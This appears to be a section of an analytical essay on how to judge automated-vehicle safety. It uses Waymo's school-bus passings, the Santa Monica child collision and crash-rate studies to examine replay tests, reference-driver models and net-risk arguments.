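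The replay test also misses failures when neither driver can avoid a collision. In case B, the FSM hits the adversary at about 4.4 m/s, while a tested vehicle that never brakes hits it at 10 m/s, with about five times the collision energy. Because both runs end in a collision, the test does not count the tested vehicle as having failed. Comparing the two impact speeds would reveal the lack of braking, and Waymo made a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica.

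## Violations without a collision and collisions without a clear fault

A replay with a reference driver requires a collision. But a vehicle can break a rule without hitting anyone, or hit someone when people disagree about what a careful driver would have done. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has had a recent case of each.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out an arm with a stop sign. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo vehicle driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The agency said the vehicle passed near students who were getting off, then drove along the whole left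 side of the bus and past its stop arm.

By 1 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, and Atlanta's public schools knew of six. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes a letter from the Austin district about one case, in which the vehicle drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, but Waymo refused.

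Waymo then recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August that changed how the vehicles predict what others will do. The software also had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses. After the change, a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to this fault, and had updated every vehicle by 17 November.

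Some of the other passings may have had different causes, and a later one apparently did. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes an encounter in Austin on 12 January 2026 between a Waymo vehicle and a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo vehicle stopped first, and three cars in the lane beside it then passed the bus. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Nobody crashed, and five of the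 six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles.

Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses into the spring. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Audacy. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency did so because most of the incidents happened after the date of the remedy. Waymo responded, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Part of that record is weak evidence because schools are closed for much of the summer, but the autumn term had been running for more than two months by then.

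### Which definitions register the passings

No collisions were reported before or after the remedy, so counting collisions cannot show whether it worked. The property d(t) > 0 held in every reported case. TTC is infinite as long as nobody is in the vehicle's path, and the harm measures cannot be calculated without an impact.

RSS may not show a violation either. Its basic rules limit how close the vehicle comes to other road users, and a vehicle two lanes from a stationary bus is not close. Its duty to allow for hidden road users is more relevant, since a child could run out from in front of the bus. Suppose that on 12 January the two lanes between the bus and the Waymo vehicle were each 3.5 m wide. A child running at 3 m/s would take 2.3 s to cross them. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.75 s stops within 15.8 m. If the child appears when the vehicle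 is further away than that, it can stop in time. If she appears when it is nearer, a vehicle 5 m long that keeps its speed clears her path within 2.1 s, before she reaches it. On these assumptions the vehicle could not have hit her, but it still broke the law, which applies whatever the result of this calculation. In Atlanta, where the vehicle passed near students who were getting off, the margin was presumably much smaller.

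A traffic rule written as a formula does register the passings. For a vehicle that has not yet reached the bus when the signals come on, let x(t) be the distance it still has to go before it draws level with the bus, counted as negative once it is past. The robustness of the rule is then

ρ = the minimum of x(t) over all times at which the signals are active.

A vehicle that waits 10 m short of the bus scores +10, and one that is 30 m beyond it when the arms fold back scores −30. The sign correctly distinguishes the violation from the legal stop, but the size does not measure danger well, because the score is −30 whether the road was empty or a student was still crossing. Post-encroachment time would distinguish these two cases if the vehicle's path crossed the student's.

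The recall also shows why a tester needs to rank the rules independently of the software under test. Waymo's remedy stops the software from putting not blocking a bus above the duty to stay stopped. If a tester had copied the software's ranking from before the remedy, the Rulebook would have ranked the illegal trajectory above the legal one.

Every one of these passings is a failure by the standard of a competent and careful driver. The average driver is a much weaker standard, judging by the five other vehicles on 12 January. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believes its November update made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses. Even if that is true, each later passing could still be a failure.

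The 12 January case also depends on what counts as the tested vehicle. A simulation of the driving software that assumes the remote assistant always answers correctly would not reproduce it. The tester would have to include wrong answers from the assistant and check whether the vehicle remains stopped when its own cameras can see an extended stop arm.

A rate of violations also needs a suitable denominator. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault fell within about seven weeks. The fleet drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, which gives about one citation per 1.2 million miles. Nearly all of those miles were driven with no stopped school bus in sight, so the share of stopped buses that the vehicles passed illegally would be more informative.

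NHTSA treats such breaches as a safety matter even when no one has been injured. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, describes the investigation as covering the system's ability to follow traffic laws concerning school buses. Waymo concedes in its filing that driving past a stopped bus may raise the risk of a collision compared with remaining stationary.

### The child in Santa Monica

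On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo vehicle struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The latest official findings are in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March. The vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle, moved forward and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo vehicle, which was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s), braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

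The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. At 17 mph, a vehicle covers that distance in less than two seconds. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), published within days, Waymo states that its vehicle detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the human driver's impact would have had more than five times the energy, since (14/6)² ≈ 5.4.

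Waymo does not name the model in that statement, but it is probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues described NIEON in 2022 in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. It represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, and the researchers point out that no real person drives like that all the time. They tested it in 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. NIEON prevented 10 of the collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 12 and reduced the risk by 93%.

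In these tests, NIEON starts with the speed and position that Waymo's software had when the conflict began. The researchers chose this to isolate the quality of the emergency response, which they call collision avoidance. They distinguish it from conflict avoidance, which is driving so that the emergency doesn't arise, for example by keeping to the speed limit and "managing occlusions" (places where something blocks the view). A girl hidden behind an SUV is a case of occlusion, and the comparison leaves out how the driver approached it.

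### When the comparison starts

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-author of *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, objects to this. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route, and would not have needed an emergency stop. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he makes the general point that calling a crash physically unavoidable can be unconvincing if such a driver would have responded to the risks of the place beforehand.

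NHTSA's investigation covers the same earlier period. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation examines whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" and adhered to posted speed limits.

The published speeds allow a rough calculation of how much approach speed matters. It assumes the modelled human needs 0.75 s to react and both drivers then brake steadily at 8 m/s². Slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.2 m, and the human covers 5.7 m before braking, so the girl must have appeared about 6.9 m ahead. Waymo's vehicle needed 3.2 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph, which implies a delay of about 0.49 s. The table keeps the distance and both delays fixed and varies only the approach speed.

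| Speed when the girl appears | Attentive human | Waymo's vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits her at 14 mph | hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | hits her at 9 mph | stops 0.8 m short |
| 13 mph | stops 0.4 m short | stops 1.9 m short |

If the comparison starts when the girl appears, both drivers arrive at 17 mph and hit her, so under the replay test the collision is not attributable to the tested vehicle. If it starts half a block earlier, and the reference driver slows to 13 mph for the school and the queue, only the tested vehicle hits her, and the collision is attributable to it. The collision, the girl's movements and the human reaction time are the same in both versions.

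The calculation is crude, because the speeds are rounded and real braking builds up gradually, but the main result is not very sensitive to the assumptions. For human reaction times from 0.5 to 1 s, the highest speed from which the human could stop in time ranges from 12.9 to 14.1 mph. Waymo's vehicle would have stopped in time from about 16 mph in each case. At the 15 mph limit that had applied 12 m earlier, the same reaction and braking would have prevented the collision.

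Starting earlier brings back the problem of perfect foresight. The fair test is whether the driver would take the precaution at every similar place, including the many where no child runs out. Driving 100 m at 13 mph takes 4 seconds longer than at 17 mph. That delay seems reasonable to expect beside a queue of parents' cars at drop-off time.

Another defence of the vehicle does not depend on the starting point. Riggs, of the University of San Francisco, observes in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's vehicles keep to the speed limit, which many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl much more. This is a good argument that the vehicle drove better than many humans would have. It does not rebut Koopman's criticism, because Koopman's standard is a careful driver rather than a typical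 one. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes the choice of benchmark as one between an always-attentive driver and a driver who adjusts to the context.

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a model called the Reference Driver, or ReD. It simulates how a driver updates beliefs about what others will do and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Unlike models of last-second reactions, ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. The announcement does not include a rerun of the Santa Monica collision with ReD. A rerun would be useful if it began at the school gate and Waymo published ReD's approach speed along with the result. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, has asked Waymo to release its video of the collision, which would let outsiders check what was visible and when.

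### Whether fewer crashes can excuse a fault

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo pointed to its overall record, claiming five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, accept that automated vehicles should cause no more total harm than human drivers, but they deny that a good overall record is enough to show acceptable safety.

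Koopman and Widen first argue that a total is hard to interpret. It has to be compared with human driving of the same kind, because the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania differs about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. Newer cars also have automatic emergency braking, so a fleet can be safer than the average human-driven car even if its driving software is less safe than a human driver in the same car. Deaths are also too rare to allow an early comparison, at about one per 74 million miles in the United States. This last point is somewhat weaker now than when Koopman and Widen wrote, when companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding two million a week. At that pace it would have reached 200 million in the summer of 2026, but at the national rate fewer than three deaths would be expected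 over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a total death count does not show who is harmed. In one of their hypothetical cases, deaths fall by half but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They cite Noah Goodall's example of vehicles that save 1,000 occupants but kill 100 additional pedestrians. The net saving is 900 lives, but the pedestrians bear a risk from which others benefit. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject such a transfer of risk, especially if it falls on a vulnerable group.

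The premise about negligence is that courts decide whether somebody drove negligently from the facts of the case, not the driver's record. Somebody who saves a thousand lives, the paper says, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". It sees no reason to treat a computer driver differently, so a fleet that halves the number of deaths would still be answerable for running a red light and killing someone. The paper concludes from its premises that the total number of deaths must fall, and that the developer must also avoid negligent driving and shifting risk onto others.

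Independent data have greatly strengthened the reply to this argument. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal reports of crashes involving driverless vehicles with state records of police-reported crashes. The main result, given in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that a person would typically report.

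The study has unavoidable limits. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes as duplicates, events off public roads or events that were not true crashes. They could estimate a rate only for Waymo because no other major operator volunteers its driverless mileage. Even so, only a very large error in these steps could account for the gap between 32 and 100.

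The strongest reply concerns the consequences of acting on a fault. Suppose Waymo had stopped operating in Austin during school-bus hours and people had driven the same trips themselves. Based on the IIHS figures, crashes per mile on those trips would have roughly tripled, and human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Waymo's own figures on pedestrians are also evidence against the suspicion that its safety gains came with more harm to pedestrians. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

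This reply works against anyone who would ban the vehicles until they make no mistakes, but Koopman and Widen ask only for the standard of care that already applies to people. The reply also assumes that the only alternative to the faulty software was a human driver. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* mentions another, which was to put safety drivers in the vehicles during those hours. Once a fault is known, the relevant comparison is with the same fleet without the fault, and a low crash rate is no argument against repairing the fault. The aggregate record does matter in the weeks before the repair, when a company has to choose between running imperfect software and withdrawing it.

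The crash data also don't measure the fault in question. Streetsblog USA (2026) points out that the study covers collisions and leaves out incidents in which vehicles pass stopped school buses or block emergency vehicles. The 68% figure would be the same if Waymo's vehicles had passed ten times as many stopped buses without hitting anyone.

Koopman and Widen's argument is weakest where they infer what is acceptable from what the public will accept. People may reject a technology that saves lives because its failures look strange, but that would not make them right to reject it. The premise about negligence does not depend on this inference. A company can save lives overall and still owe compensation and a repair to the people its negligence puts at risk.

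### A lawful stop and the car behind

A hypothetical case shows how a definition based on blame can fail. The tested vehicle drives through a town at 14 m/s (50 km/h) with another car 10 m behind it at the same speed. A child runs out 30 m ahead. After a delay of 0.75 s, 19.5 m remain, and the tested vehicle must brake at 5 m/s² or harder to stop in time. It brakes at 6 m/s². The driver behind reacts 1 s later and brakes equally hard. By then the gap has shrunk to 7 m and is closing at 6 m/s, so the second car hits the tested vehicle 2.2 s after it began to brake.

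The tested vehicle braked for a child and was hit from behind, which a collision count records as a crash. Under RSS, the car behind was following far too closely, and the tested vehicle braked within the limit allowed for a lead vehicle, set here at 8 m/s². A reference driver in the tested vehicle could not have avoided a collision either, since even braking at 5 m/s², the gentlest rate that avoids hitting the child, leads to a light rear-end collision.

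Now suppose the child only stands at the kerb and the tested vehicle brakes as before, out of caution. Both cars follow the same trajectories as in the first case, and RSS again assigns responsibility to the driver behind. But a careful driver would have slowed more gently. If the tested vehicle had slowed at 3 m/s², the car behind could have matched its speed with 7 m to spare. The replay test therefore attributes the second collision to the tested vehicle, provided that the reference driver responds to people at the kerb as a careful human would. A reference model that responds only to the car ahead would give the same result, but only because it ignores the child and would not brake at all.

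Scanlon and colleagues excluded rear-ended vehicles from their comparison because no action by the vehicle in front was likely to help. This is sensible for a car standing in a queue, but it would be a mistake for a car that caused the collision by braking abruptly.

Koopman and Widen describe a whole fleet with this problem. Other drivers run into its vehicles twice as often as into human-driven cars, and the driver behind always gets the blame. They attribute such crashes partly to phantom braking, in which a vehicle stops hard for no reason that the driver behind can see. They propose requiring two comparisons with human drivers, one for crashes that are the vehicle's fault and one for all crashes. Waymo's published figures meet part of this requirement because they include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

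One rear-end collision proves little about the vehicle in front, but a high rate of them can reveal a failure. If human drivers would be hit from behind 10 times on average over the distance a fleet has driven, and the fleet has been hit 20 times, the probability of 20 or more by chance is about 0.3%, assuming the collisions are independent. The tester should then look at how the vehicles brake, even if the police blamed the other driver in all 20 collisions.
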